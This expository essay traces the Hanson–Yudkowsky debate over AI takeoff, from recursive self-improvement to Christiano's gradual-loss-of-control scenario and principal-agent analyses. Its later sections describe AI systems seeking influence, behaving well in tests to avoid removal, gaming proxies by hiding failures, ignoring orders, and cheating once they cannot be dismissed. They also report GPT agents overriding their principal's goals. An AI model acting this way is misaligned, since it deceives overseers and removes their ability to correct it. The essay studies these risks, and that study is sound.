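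A smarter AI might find ways to speed up the other 10 percent too. Häggström then asked why a person with a better word processor could not do the same. The natural answer is that thinking helps with every other part of research, while typing helps with very few. This is a large difference in degree, but whether it is enough for a foom depends on how much of the remaining work an AI can speed up by thinking.

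### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky considered the human brain the best evidence that changes to a mind's design can have very large effects. By his figures, people share about 95 percent of their genetic material with chimpanzees, and the two lines separated only a few million years ago. He guessed that the large mental differences between them came from a cascade. Skill at predicting others' behavior could have helped our ancestors to understand themselves, then to develop language, and then to compete in politics, which rewarded cleverness still more. He said that nobody could speak with authority about the details.

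He also used this history against the idea that each gain in intelligence would be exponentially harder to get. Natural selection had worked on our ancestors with roughly constant power, he argued, yet it had not needed exponentially more time for each step towards the human brain. If selection did not face steeply diminishing returns, an AI that was getting better at improving itself should do much better.

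Hanson attributed the human lead to the barrier between species. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was treating a larger prefrontal cortex as a product like Engelbart's mouse.

Hanson's explanation is about why the gains did not spread, while Yudkowsky's is about why they were so large. Both can be true, and Yudkowsky's argument needs both, because a large gain that spreads quickly gives nobody a decisive lead. The comparison also rests on a single case, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and the process behind it was very unlike human thought. It covers only the distance from an ape's intelligence to a person's, and the returns might be different beyond that.

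In the post "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky imagined two observers who had never seen intelligence and were arguing over what the newly evolved humans might do. The sceptic found the believer's predictions absurd, although they came true. Häggström enjoyed this dialogue but was uneasy that it resembled the argument that people laughed at Galileo and he was right. Unprecedented things do happen, but that is little evidence that a particular one will.

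### One project, no date

Yudkowsky concluded that the first AI to cross the threshold of recursive self-improvement could become far more capable than everyone else, including other AI projects. Nobody would then be able to correct its goals, so its makers had to get them right beforehand.

He did not say when this would happen. As a teenager in 1996, he wrote an essay assuming that computing speeds would double every two years of researchers' work. Once AIs did the research, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so the infinite series would end within four years. By 2008 he had rejected this kind of calculation. In "The Weak Inside View" he wrote that the hardware needed for a mind depends on how well someone designs it, so he could not predict a date from a trend in computing speed. He claimed only "loose, qualitative conclusions",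 such as that progress should speed up if engineers thought a million times faster.

Hanson had noticed in June that Yudkowsky offered no timetable that conflicted with his own. But in November he took Yudkowsky to believe that hand-coded AI was likely within a few decades, and asked for the analysis behind that belief. In his answers, Yudkowsky discussed what would happen after an AI could improve itself, but did not explain why anyone should expect such an AI soon.

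### The closing posts

In "What Core Argument?", posted in December, Hanson said he had looked for Yudkowsky's core argument and found little. As he understood it, a single AI would go from unimportant to taking over the world in about a week. He guessed that its capability would have to grow by over 20 orders of magnitude, or about 60 doublings. That is about one doubling every three hours, whereas he forecast that the whole economy would double every week to every month.

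Hanson thought that hardly any AI researchers or growth economists would predict anything like it. He argued that many things in an economy speed each other up, but the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate because other things slow it down. Anyone can build a model in which growth becomes infinite, he said, by picking two things that help each other and leaving out the rest. He added that he did not yet understand how the comparison with chimpanzees was supposed to rule out diminishing returns.

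Yudkowsky replied on 11 December with "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions without the supporting arguments. He still thought a foom would probably be fast by human standards, but one that took two years would be enough for his argument. Allowing for this longer timeline weakened Hanson's objection to the one-week scenario, but it also gave rivals much longer to catch up or copy.

In the list, Yudkowsky also explained why he expected a foom to go badly by default. An AI built by researchers with only a shallow understanding of it would change itself haphazardly, and its goals might drift. Eventually it would be clever enough to protect whatever goals it then had, and they would stay fixed for good. To avoid this, its makers would need a way to guarantee that its goals survived an enormous number of changes to its design.

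Hanson objected in the comments that many people would regard an attempt to build an AI that took over the world as an act of war against them, however kind its goals. Yudkowsky answered in "Not Taking Over the World" that he had no wish to rule anyone, but that it was hard to see how someone could create so powerful an AI without deciding the world's future in some way. He argued that even an AI that held back would be choosing to allow harms it could prevent. He asked readers what they would do with such power, though neither post established whether anyone would ever have it.

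### What the argument turned on

Kaj Sotala later summarised the debate in 56 pages for the book, and Häggström thought his summary competent and fair. Hanson and Yudkowsky themselves made these cruxes explicit, mostly in comments under each other's posts:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Are farming and industry good guides to self-improving AI? | No. Only the origin of life was an event of comparable size. | Yes, because all of them can be described as sudden increases in growth. |
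| Do changes to the process of improvement have special power? | Yes, if a system can rewrite the whole process. | They may be larger on average, but many other things matter. |
| Can the economics of innovation explain improvements to a mind's design? | Not without concepts from outside economics. | Yes, and it has been tested on many other cases. |
| Would one AI's improvements soon spread to others? | Probably not, and people could not use them in any case. | Yes, unless someone can identify a new barrier. |
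| Could self-improvement produce a slow takeoff? | Only if the returns fell within a narrow range. | Yes, because people find the easy improvements first. |

Hanson called the spread of improvements "the key point" on which he was still waiting for a clear argument. Yudkowsky considered the choice of historical comparisons "precisely the issue at hand". He wrote that he might have to give up his own theory if Hanson had a simpler causal model that fitted the data well and made testable predictions. He did not think a list of past growth rates was such a model, because it left out their causes.

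### Two ways to reason about something new

Much of this concerned how to reason about an event without close precedents. Yudkowsky thought the right method depended on the problem. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they understood all its parts. People planning an ordinary project do better to ask how long similar projects took, since their own plans are usually too optimistic. He thought both methods fail when the underlying causes change. That leaves what he called the weak inside view, which means reasoning about those causes and accepting a rough conclusion when the evidence strongly favours one side.

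Yudkowsky used the death of Socrates to distinguish two ways of making predictions. You can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. You can also predict it from what the poison does to nerves and muscles, even if you have never seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky wanted to reason about AI in the second way. But a chemist who does this relies on laws that others have tested on many other molecules, and Hanson complained that nobody had tested Yudkowsky's laws of optimisation like that.

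Yudkowsky answered that a theory needs less support when it predicts less. He would need a close fit to past data to forecast a doubling time, but not to predict that nobody will find Precambrian rabbit fossils. He thought it was nearly as easy to predict whether a takeoff would be gradual, but he and Hanson disagreed on that question, so Hanson had little reason to accept that it was easy. Yudkowsky also tried to think of a past case in which his method had clashed with trend extrapolation, to see which did better. He could not think of one, but allowed that he might not know enough history.

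Häggström described Hanson as relying more on induction and Yudkowsky as more willing to deduce new things from mechanisms. He found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book. As a statistician, he thought Hanson had too few data points and too little explanation of why the pattern should continue.

### Why they still disagreed

The disagreement itself bothered both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot go on disagreeing if they know each other's estimates. Yudkowsky wrote that he and Hanson both knew that "disagreement is not allowed". Häggström doubted that their disagreement made either of them irrational, because nobody has shown which prior beliefs a rational person should start with.

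Yudkowsky attributed his disagreement with Hanson to very different intuitions that were hard to put into words. Each found it more obvious that the other was wrong than that the other was rational. He also thought Hanson wrongly expected to know what Yudkowsky would say next. He therefore wanted to go through the subject in order and settle each disagreement as it came up. He feared that if they started from their conclusions, they would only look for reasons to defend them.

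Hanson attributed the disagreement to their different concepts and to how much each of them relied on his own analysis. He also wanted Yudkowsky to get to the point. He said that at talks he waits for the speaker's main claim and then challenges only what matters to it, and that he would be very surprised if everything Yudkowsky had written so far mattered to their main disagreement.

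## The takeoff dispute from 2011 to 2017

Yudkowsky gave a shorter version of his argument on 29 June 2011, when he and Hanson debated for ninety minutes at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The question was whether the first group to achieve an "intelligence explosion", in which smarter minds build still smarter ones, would quickly control a much larger share of its new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued that it would, and Hanson argued that it would not.

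Hanson began by telling the audience that Yudkowsky might be right, that somebody should work on the possibility, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. He also expected machines to take over most of the world's thinking eventually. But he doubted the scenario Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team adds a few deep insights to published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Hanson compared this to Captain Nemo inventing a whole submarine technology on an island with a few helpers.

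### Architecture and content

Most of the debate was about whether a mind's power comes from its overall design (its architecture) or from its knowledge and particular skills (its content). Hanson compared a mind to New York. A planner could list the city's faults and lay out a better one in the desert, but hardly anyone would move there, because thousands of small things make a city good. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

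In the transcript that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. He took at least 90 percent of that to be junk, and the genome's thirty thousand or so genes have to build the whole body. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights as large as Judea Pearl's work on causality, though he admitted that this was mostly intuition. The genome limits how complicated a newborn's brain can be, but an adult's brain also holds decades of learning, much of it from other people, which is what Hanson meant by "content".

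Yudkowsky returned to chimpanzees, which have almost the same brain areas as people but contribute nothing to science. Hanson said that chimpanzees could do many jobs if they were willing to take orders, as the few domesticated species are. When Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson didn't fully answer the question, saying only that plenty of laboratory roles don't need much intelligence. He did better when he accepted that something important had happened to humans and asked how many more such things were left to find. He thought an AI that started out knowing almost nothing would need a lot of them, while Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough.

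Yudkowsky also brought up Cyc, Lenat's store of everyday knowledge, which should have been a promising route by Hanson's theory but had been growing for years without taking off. Hanson replied that nobody had known how much knowledge it would need. Yudkowsky said that the theory was still falsifiable, and that each year without a result counted a little more against it.

### Speed, leaks and the vote

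Yudkowsky pointed out that his laptop ran at two billion cycles a second and a brain at about two hundred. A machine that could think a million times faster than a brain would finish a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Hanson answered that other people had the same computers in their basements. If every team gets the same speedup, the economy may grow faster, but no team gains a lead.

This led Yudkowsky to complain that Hanson kept switching between saying that there was no enormous gap in ability to cross and saying that everybody would cross it together. An audience member tried to connect the two positions by asking whether a quicker passage from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability would make a local takeover more likely. Both debaters eventually agreed that it would, if all other speeds stayed the same. Hanson added that a year is a long time if the world economy doubles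 every month, so what matters is a project's speed relative to everyone else's.

They also disagreed about how well a project could keep its lead. Yudkowsky asked for an example of an industry whose firms trade discoveries with one another while hiding them from outsiders. Hanson offered Silicon Valley, where companies accept that employees will take secrets elsewhere because the companies also gain from each other's leaks. Yudkowsky said that this was closer to publication than to trade, and that an organisation willing to make sacrifices for secrecy, such as the US National Security Agency, could keep its discoveries secret. Hanson's better argument was that a single decisive insight is much more likely to produce one winner than many insights are. A team with thirty insights that its rivals lack may have almost no lead if the rivals have thirty that it lacks.

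Hanson himself offered brain emulation as one case with a sharp threshold. Even a nearly correct emulation is useless, but a correct one works as well as a person and can be copied. Yudkowsky compared this to dialling a phone number, where getting 90 percent of the digits right still doesn't reach the person. He thought general intelligence had the same kind of threshold, but Hanson was more sceptical.

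Before the debate, 45 audience members voted for the motion and 40 against. Afterwards, 32 voted for and 33 against. Yudkowsky's side had lost 13 votes and Hanson's 7, so the debate mainly made people less sure. The moderator called the tally highly unscientific. Hanson wrote that he had "won" in the same way against Caplan, and that this probably had little to do with him because contrarians usually win such debates.

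### Hanson's account of the debate

Four days later, in "Debating Yudkowsky", Hanson reduced the dispute to the size and power of undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking. He left out the advantages of silicon and editable code because every AI team would have them. He then listed and answered six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful insights.

| Yudkowsky's reason, as Hanson listed it | Hanson's answer |
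|---|---|
| People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. | Clever people may marry each other, or brain chemistry may affect all tasks. Neither requires a special design. |
| Human reasoning fails in many specific ways. | Minds trade accuracy for speed and cost, and the errors may do little harm in ordinary choices. |
| Humans completely dominated chimpanzees. | Language let humans accumulate culture, which chimpanzees could not copy. |
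| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists. | Nor can many people, and there is no reason to think those people's brains have a different architecture. |
| The invention of science sped up many fields. | Science needed a large enough community, with no change to the brain. |
| Researchers working on AGI concentrate on architecture and share little content. | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights. |

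Hanson began his own case with studies of innovation, which find that most of the value comes from many small improvements. He added that older AI researchers usually recognise a new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones. In his view, most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously, and recent successes had come mostly from combining many small contributions. His example was Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February.

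He concluded that one team was quite unlikely to go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky had also allowed for a foom that took two years, which this conclusion did not rule out.

### Reference classes again

In a June 2012 comment on LessWrong, Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis", in which each person picks a favourite comparison and refuses to consider anyone else's. He wrote that Hanson's "one true analogy" was to farming and industry, and that he had never managed to talk Hanson out of it.

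Hanson replied on 18 February 2013 with "Foom Debate, Again", in which he denied that he had one true analogy. He thought the three great accelerations, which brought humans, farming and industry, gave a useful but weak starting point. They suggested that such events are very rare, that each spread its gains more equally than the last, and that all three came mainly from better ways to share innovations. He agreed that AIs that could deliberately redesign themselves would be something new, but argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over a few million years, while the overall growth rate had jumped only three times. He therefore thought one more factor was unlikely to cause a foom, unless it was special in terms of the concepts economists already used to explain growth.

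The probability this supports depends on how many factors one counts. If there were sixty, three jumps would suggest a 5 percent chance that the next factor causes one, and the chance that a single project captures the gains would be lower still. But Hanson did not list the factors, and there is no obvious rule for deciding whether writing, for example, is one factor or several. He did acknowledge a similar difficulty in Yudkowsky's theory, which depends on which changes to a system count as "basic". He thought people should form such judgements by studying the literature on economic growth, at least until someone saw an AI substantially improving itself.

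### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Two months later Yudkowsky tried to put the dispute in terms an economist could use. According to the abstract in MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), several writers had proposed formulas for sharp speedups in growth, but hardly anyone had dealt formally with the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of a machine that builds a smarter version of itself. In his 93-page report, Yudkowsky identified the central issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI improves when it uses its thinking to become better at thinking, and how that return changes as it improves.

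The simplest way to write this down is

dI/dt = I^a

Here *I* is the AI's ability, *t* is time, and *a* measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement. Suppose *I* starts at 1. Solving the equation gives

I = (1 + (1 − a)t)^(1/(1 − a)), or I = e^t when a = 1

| Value of *a* | What happens to ability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reaches 36 at *t* = 10 |
| 0.9 | Reaches 1,024 at *t* = 10 |
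| 1 | Reaches about 22,000 at *t* = 10 |
| 1.1 | Becomes infinite at *t* = 10 |
| 1.5 | Becomes infinite at *t* = 2 |

With *a* below 1, the AI keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. With *a* equal to 1, doublings come at a steady rate, like a growth mode in Hanson's history. With *a* above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before and the formula reaches infinity at a finite time. No real machine could do that, so a limit the equation leaves out, such as hardware, energy or slow experiments, would have to take effect first.

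The same equation shows why returns matter for locality. If two projects share nothing and one starts 10 percent ahead, its lead shrinks to under 2 percent by *t* = 10 when *a* is 0.5, and stays at 10 percent when *a* is 1. When *a* is 1.5, the leader's ability becomes infinite while the follower's is only about 460. But if discoveries leak freely, as Hanson expected, both projects draw on one pool of knowledge and speed up together. A high value of *a* can then mean a very fast takeoff with no single winner.

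This is only an illustration, and there was little evidence for any particular value of *a*. Yudkowsky discussed human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs, none of which involved a mind redesigning itself. *New report*, an outline of the report on LessWrong, lists several of the difficulties. One is that natural selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger as our ancestors evolved. In 2008 Yudkowsky had treated it as roughly constant and argued that steady progress towards the human brain ruled out steeply diminishing returns. If selection was getting stronger, progress could have stayed steady even while returns fell. Another is that intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. The curve of difficulty for engineers, or for an AI, is also almost certainly different from the curve for evolution.

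Yudkowsky presented the subject as an open problem. He wanted each side to state its assumed returns formally and say which possibilities history had already ruled out. Good had started from a machine more intelligent than any human, but Yudkowsky thought a much weaker one might be able to begin the process.

Writing for Econlib in 2013, Caplan agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one ever came, would arrive gradually and in many places at once. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. He wrote that people can imagine someone clever enough to keep making himself cleverer, but that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination.

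### Hanson on *Superintelligence*

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Hanson responded with a post saying he still did not understand why anyone expected a foom. Bostrom allowed that several projects might try to build a superintelligence, but suggested that probably only the first to succeed would matter. He expected the gaps between projects to resemble the years or decades between countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets. In one of his graphs, a project that starts small improves much faster than the rest of the world.

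Hanson asked why Bostrom's project would improve so quickly. It would have to become better at improving software than everyone else put together, although everyone else was already trying as hard as they could. Delays between rival projects might explain how a leader stays ahead for a while, but not how the project overtakes the world from a tiny start.

In the comments on a follow-up post, a reader asked Hanson what he thought of "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", in which Yudkowsky had recast their dispute in economic terms more than a year earlier. Hanson hadn't known that the report existed. After looking at its section on local and global fooms, he said that it made Yudkowsky's view clearer and confirmed that architecture was the main reason for that view. He still didn't think architecture mattered that much, and he still had little idea what Bostrom's reason was.

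Another reader proposed an economic model whose parameters could be set to produce either a foom or no foom, so that the two sides could share a model and argue about the numbers. This was close to what Yudkowsky had asked for. A third reader pointed out that no blacksmith used industry to take over the world, but some countries gained a large advantage from it and Europe as a whole came to dominate. Whether AI produces a single winner might then depend on whether AI firms are more like blacksmiths, countries or continents. Hanson had been comparing projects with firms and cities, but the history of industry doesn't show that this is the right scale.

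### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It used one neural network both to suggest moves and to judge positions, while earlier versions of AlphaGo had used two. As it played against itself, it searched ahead from the moves the network suggested and usually found better ones. DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of these searches, which improved the next searches. The program passed the best human players after three days and became the strongest version of AlphaGo so far.

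Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. As he remembered the 2008 debate, Hanson had argued that the need for accumulated human knowledge would keep any one AI from advancing quickly. DeepMind got a better Go program by discarding all the knowledge that players had built up over centuries. Hanson had also expected AI to need components from many companies, but one laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero with a simple design. Yudkowsky thought that if others couldn't copy the program, it was because they lacked Google's specialised chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both.

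Yudkowsky also emphasised how fast Go programs had improved. Within about two years, they went from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was losing interest in the contest. No program had rewritten itself, so even ordinary improvements in design could produce something that looked like a foom. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted this either and would have lost money betting against it. He took this to mean that the truth lay further from Hanson's position than his own view did.

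Hanson replied that AI had often improved quickly at narrow tasks, and that he had already agreed that an AI-based economy could grow faster than today's. He saw the dispute as being about whether one system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Averaged over all those tasks, he argued, progress had been slow, and at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. Computer scientists had been finding simple, general tools for decades, such as programs that sort a list or fit a line to data far better than any person can, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as one more. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and programmers spend most of their effort managing the complications. Hanson did not expect any one tool to end the need for new ones. He agreed that neither view could easily be proved wrong.

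Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system that a program can practise by playing itself, so someone could argue that the real world contains facts that even a very fast AI would take a long time to learn. He wanted anyone who relied on that assumption to write it down and watch for evidence against it, because he thought the world would end if it was false.

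AlphaGo Zero succeeded with far fewer parts than its predecessors, which counts against Hanson's 2011 claim that recent successes came from combining many small contributions. The result is weaker evidence about content, because the program still had to acquire an enormous amount of knowledge about Go. It produced that knowledge itself in three days because a computer can play and score a game almost instantly. An AI learning which drugs work or which products will sell has to wait for results from patients and customers.

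Several readers told Hanson that he was treating weak evidence as no evidence. One pointed out that similar neural networks had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games, so AlphaGo Zero was more like a third or fourth data point than a first. Another, who leaned towards Hanson's view, said two findings would move him some way towards Yudkowsky's: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated. Researchers could later look for such a record in large language models.

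## Gradual loss of control and principal-agent theory, 2019 to 2021

By 2019, Hanson had heard many people say that they were less worried about foom but had new fears that were just as serious. Christiano described one such fear on 17 March, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected people to use AI systems throughout the economy, and he described how people could then lose control gradually, without any one project getting far ahead. He thought AI would probably not cause a catastrophe by surprising its makers and quickly overpowering everyone, but he still counted a fast takeoff as a risk. If one came, he expected much the same problems to arise inside a single laboratory.

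### Measurable goals and the search for influence

Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score best, so it is most powerful when someone can measure success quickly. In Christiano's example, a campaign can try many ways of persuading a voter called Bob to vote for Alice and see which ones work, but it cannot use trial and error to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime.

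People would therefore give AI systems proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what they wanted. Christiano expected that pursuing these proxies would serve people's real goals for a while and then stop serving them. A system that police used to reduce complaints might eventually do so by hiding failures and intimidating citizens. People could respond with better measures and new rules. But as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI for that work too, and that AI would also be pursuing something easy to measure. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals in wealth and military power. Because people really would get richer for a while, well-informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

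The second half of the post was about AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, and a system that wanted influence would perform well in order to gain it. Testing for good behaviour might not remove such a system, because it would have a reason to behave well in the tests. Christiano did not know how often training would produce one. Many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, which makes the problem more likely. But developers change their systems in small steps, so they might get the goals roughly right before a system was sophisticated enough to scheme. He thought it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

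Influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful for as long as people could correct them. The danger would come once people depended on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a cyberattack might then set off a series of failures, and the influence-seeking systems would no longer gain by cooperating. People could also lose control quietly. Military leaders might give an order, find it ignored, and then find that their attempts to respond were ignored too.

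Carl Shulman, who had argued with Hanson about ems in 2008, thought the post's wording would mislead people. The news site Vox had taken the first half to mean that humans would become irrelevant. Shulman pointed out that any effective army would by then consist of robots, so AI systems with the wrong goals could take everything by force. Christiano told another commenter that he had left out complications such as war and a fast takeoff so that people could separate objections to those from objections to there being any risk at all.

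### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Christiano on 10 April in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), arguing that gradual loss of control did not fit what economists know about agents. He had earlier told Yudkowsky that foom did not fit what they know about growth. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) had already compared AI to agents. It likened the alignment problem to writing a contract that cannot cover every situation, and recommended economic research on such contracts as a guide.

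An *agency rent* is the extra income an agent can earn because the principal, the person it works for, cannot see everything it knows and does. Hanson thought it plausible that rents and other losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. For example, if people lose a tenth of the value of AI's work for them and that value rises from 100 to 1,000, their loss rises from 10 to 100, but they keep 900 instead of 90. As Hanson read him, Christiano believed that the losses would grow so much faster than the gains that people would end up catastrophically worse off. Hanson knew of no research that supported this.

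He listed conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, a lack of similar agents to choose from, and agents who can easily coordinate, but he did not include greater intelligence. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, he wrote, and still find that agency problems cause only modest losses. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king choosing advisers, and suspected that the king would do better with cleverer ones. He accepted that AI might be a special case but thought that anyone who claimed this had to argue for it.

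Hanson also thought it was too early for a large effort, just as it would have been too early to worry about cars or nuclear weapons in the year 1000. That September, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that people would know more about the problem later and could spend the money on other things now. But he conceded in the comments under his post that a few people should always be trying, because otherwise nobody could tell whether useful work had become possible. Christiano's post contains a reason not to wait for a clear warning. If people deal well with small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones before one they cannot recover from.

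### Christiano's answer

Christiano answered in the comments that these models treat the principal as perfectly rational too. He said a king who cannot follow his adviser's reasoning is in much the same position as one who lacks the adviser's information, and he thought most researchers would model the king that way. Hanson replied that only certain kinds of hidden information cause trouble, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and that smarter people do not seem to make worse agents. He said some models combine a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and they do not produce huge rents. He added that if Christiano thought a gap in intelligence created large losses, Christiano should offer a model in which it did.

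Christiano also changed the story about the child king. He wrote that the child is worse off when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to leave more and more decisions to his own advisers, until he no longer understands the competition between the kingdoms. Hanson wanted a model of this version as well.

They also disagreed about what counts as a loss. Christiano worried that people would lose influence over the future, which could happen even if they became richer. Hanson regarded this as a much older worry about relative wealth and thought Christiano's post was plainly about agents failing their principals. One commenter recalled an earlier post in which Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people want the locals to respect their property but don't expect to run the country. The commenter suspected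 that Hanson found this outcome almost as good as one in which humans stayed in charge, and that Christiano did not. If so, the two men could agree about the size of agency rents and still disagree about whether the result was a catastrophe.

### Carlier and Davidson's review

For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (February 2020), Carlier and Davidson compared both positions with the economic research and consulted several economists. They began by asking Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents. He said that ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems rich, and that people might later come into conflict with those systems. He compared this to the rise of China, which he said makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to a conflict.

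The worst losses would therefore come after the agent had done its job. An employee who saves his wages, buys a gun and shoots his employer does terrible harm, but measuring his agency rent would not reveal it. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the research did not contradict Christiano's scenario, though they thought Hanson's reading of the original post was reasonable. They also reported the researcher Ben Garfinkel's objection that people seem to have used more proxies and pursued them harder since the Industrial Revolution, yet life has kept getting better.

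The size of the rents still matters, because Christiano and Hanson agreed that AI systems would become rich through rents. Rents tend to be higher when a task is complicated and hard to monitor. Competition lowers them, and AI systems might compete a lot because they are easy to copy. Carlier and Davidson could not determine from the existing models which effect would be larger, since the models' results depend heavily on the details of each task.

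The models also rarely include a principal less capable than the agent. After a long search, including asking specialists in contract theory, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers with such a principal. Hanson was right that such models exist, but two papers give little support to a general claim that smarter agents cause no extra trouble.

They found the research even less useful for Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI does something its makers never thought of. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an example loosely based on one in a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. As Garrett described it, a principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, assuming that it will store the carbon. The agent instead finds a chemical reaction that reduces carbon dioxide but kills everyone. Garrett said that anyone could write down this model, and that economists may give such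 cases little attention because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions. Economists' models usually assume that the principal knows everything the agent can do, so they cannot show that a fatal surprise is unlikely.

Carlier and Davidson concluded that the research provided little evidence for or against either scenario, although new models might help to estimate the rents. Hanson objected in the comments that he had never called the research strong evidence. He had said that the burden of argument was on anyone who thought AI was radically different from the cases economists had studied. The review is a weaker objection to this more modest claim. But if hardly anyone has studied a weak principal with a much more capable agent, it is hard to say what result is normal.

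### Detection and dismissal

A simple example shows why economists usually find limited losses. Suppose an agent can gain 100 by cheating. The principal pays it a premium *w* above what it could earn elsewhere and catches a cheat with probability *q*. If she catches the agent, it loses both the 100 and the premium. An honest agent gets *w*. A dishonest one gets *w* + 100 with probability 1 − *q* and otherwise gets nothing. Honesty pays at least as well if

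w ≥ (1 − q)(w + 100), which simplifies to w ≥ 100(1 − q)/q

| Chance of catching a cheat (*q*) | Smallest premium that keeps the agent honest |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 |

The premium is an agency rent, and it rises steeply as cheating becomes harder to detect. But the principal can always do without the agent. If its work is worth 500 to her and paying it enough to stay honest costs 900, she can decline to hire it and be no worse off than before. A commenter under Hanson's post made the same point about the standard models, in which a rational principal never does worse than if she had kept control herself. These models therefore cannot represent an AI that leaves its users worse off.

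The example works only if the principal can act on what she finds. Suppose she detects half of all cheating but can dismiss the agent and recover her money in only a fifth of those cases. The probability that she catches and dismisses a cheating agent is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and the necessary premium rises from 100 to 900. If she can never dismiss the agent, no premium is large enough, even if she sees everything it does.

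This also explains how a system with a perfect record could start acting against people. An agent with a premium of 200 stays honest as long as the chance of detection and dismissal is at least one in three. If its employer comes to depend on it so much that the chance falls below that, the agent will start to cheat, even though its goals have not changed.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why comparing AI systems to employees might be misleading. First, people would have no alternative to AI. An employer might be able to replace one system, but only with another. Second, the AI systems together would be powerful enough to stop anyone from reversing the change.

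The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong had already made a similar objection to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). He argued that economists mostly study agents in places where strong institutions punish serious abuse. Politics offers many examples of what happens without such institutions. Richard III, the "protector" of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and then probably had him killed. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. A commenter replied that a list of deposed children proves little, because if advisers overthrow adult rulers just as often, the gap in ability may not be the problem. Armstrong's examples show that agents sometimes take everything, but they don't show how often this happens.

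Carlier and Davidson thought people could probably enforce contracts with AI systems that were about as clever as humans, or could use other AI systems to enforce them. They added that if enforcement failed, people would soon notice and stop using AI. A reader doubted that people would necessarily notice in time. In Christiano's scenario, people also have a reason to keep using AI after they notice, because anyone who stopped would fall behind. The disagreement therefore depends on whether people as a group will still be able to dismiss AI systems once they rely on them. If they can, Hanson's comparison with ordinary agents is a good one. Research on the size of agency rents cannot settle this, because the models assume that somebody will enforce the contract.

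Experiments on existing models have the same limitation. In a comment under Hanson's post, researchers described a 2023 paper by S. Phelps and R. Ranson, who found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. The agents' interests did conflict with their principal's, but the experimenters could switch the agents off at any time.

### Acemoglu and Alexander on present harms

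Hanson thought people were worrying about advanced AI too early, while Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought they were neglecting the AI they already had. In *The AI we should fear is already here*, published in the *Washington Post* on 21 July, Acemoglu (2021) argued that AI was displacing workers, helping governments and employers to watch people, distorting public debate, and influencing bail decisions and prison sentences. He wanted society and government to oversee how companies and officials used it. He ended by urging people to recognise these harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

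Alexander answered later that month in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* (2021). His main objection was that present harm is no evidence against future harm. Nobody would argue that climate change is causing wildfires now and therefore cannot cause famine by 2100. He also thought work on the two problems could overlap, since research into how an algorithm makes parole decisions might later help show whether a more powerful system is hiding its goals.

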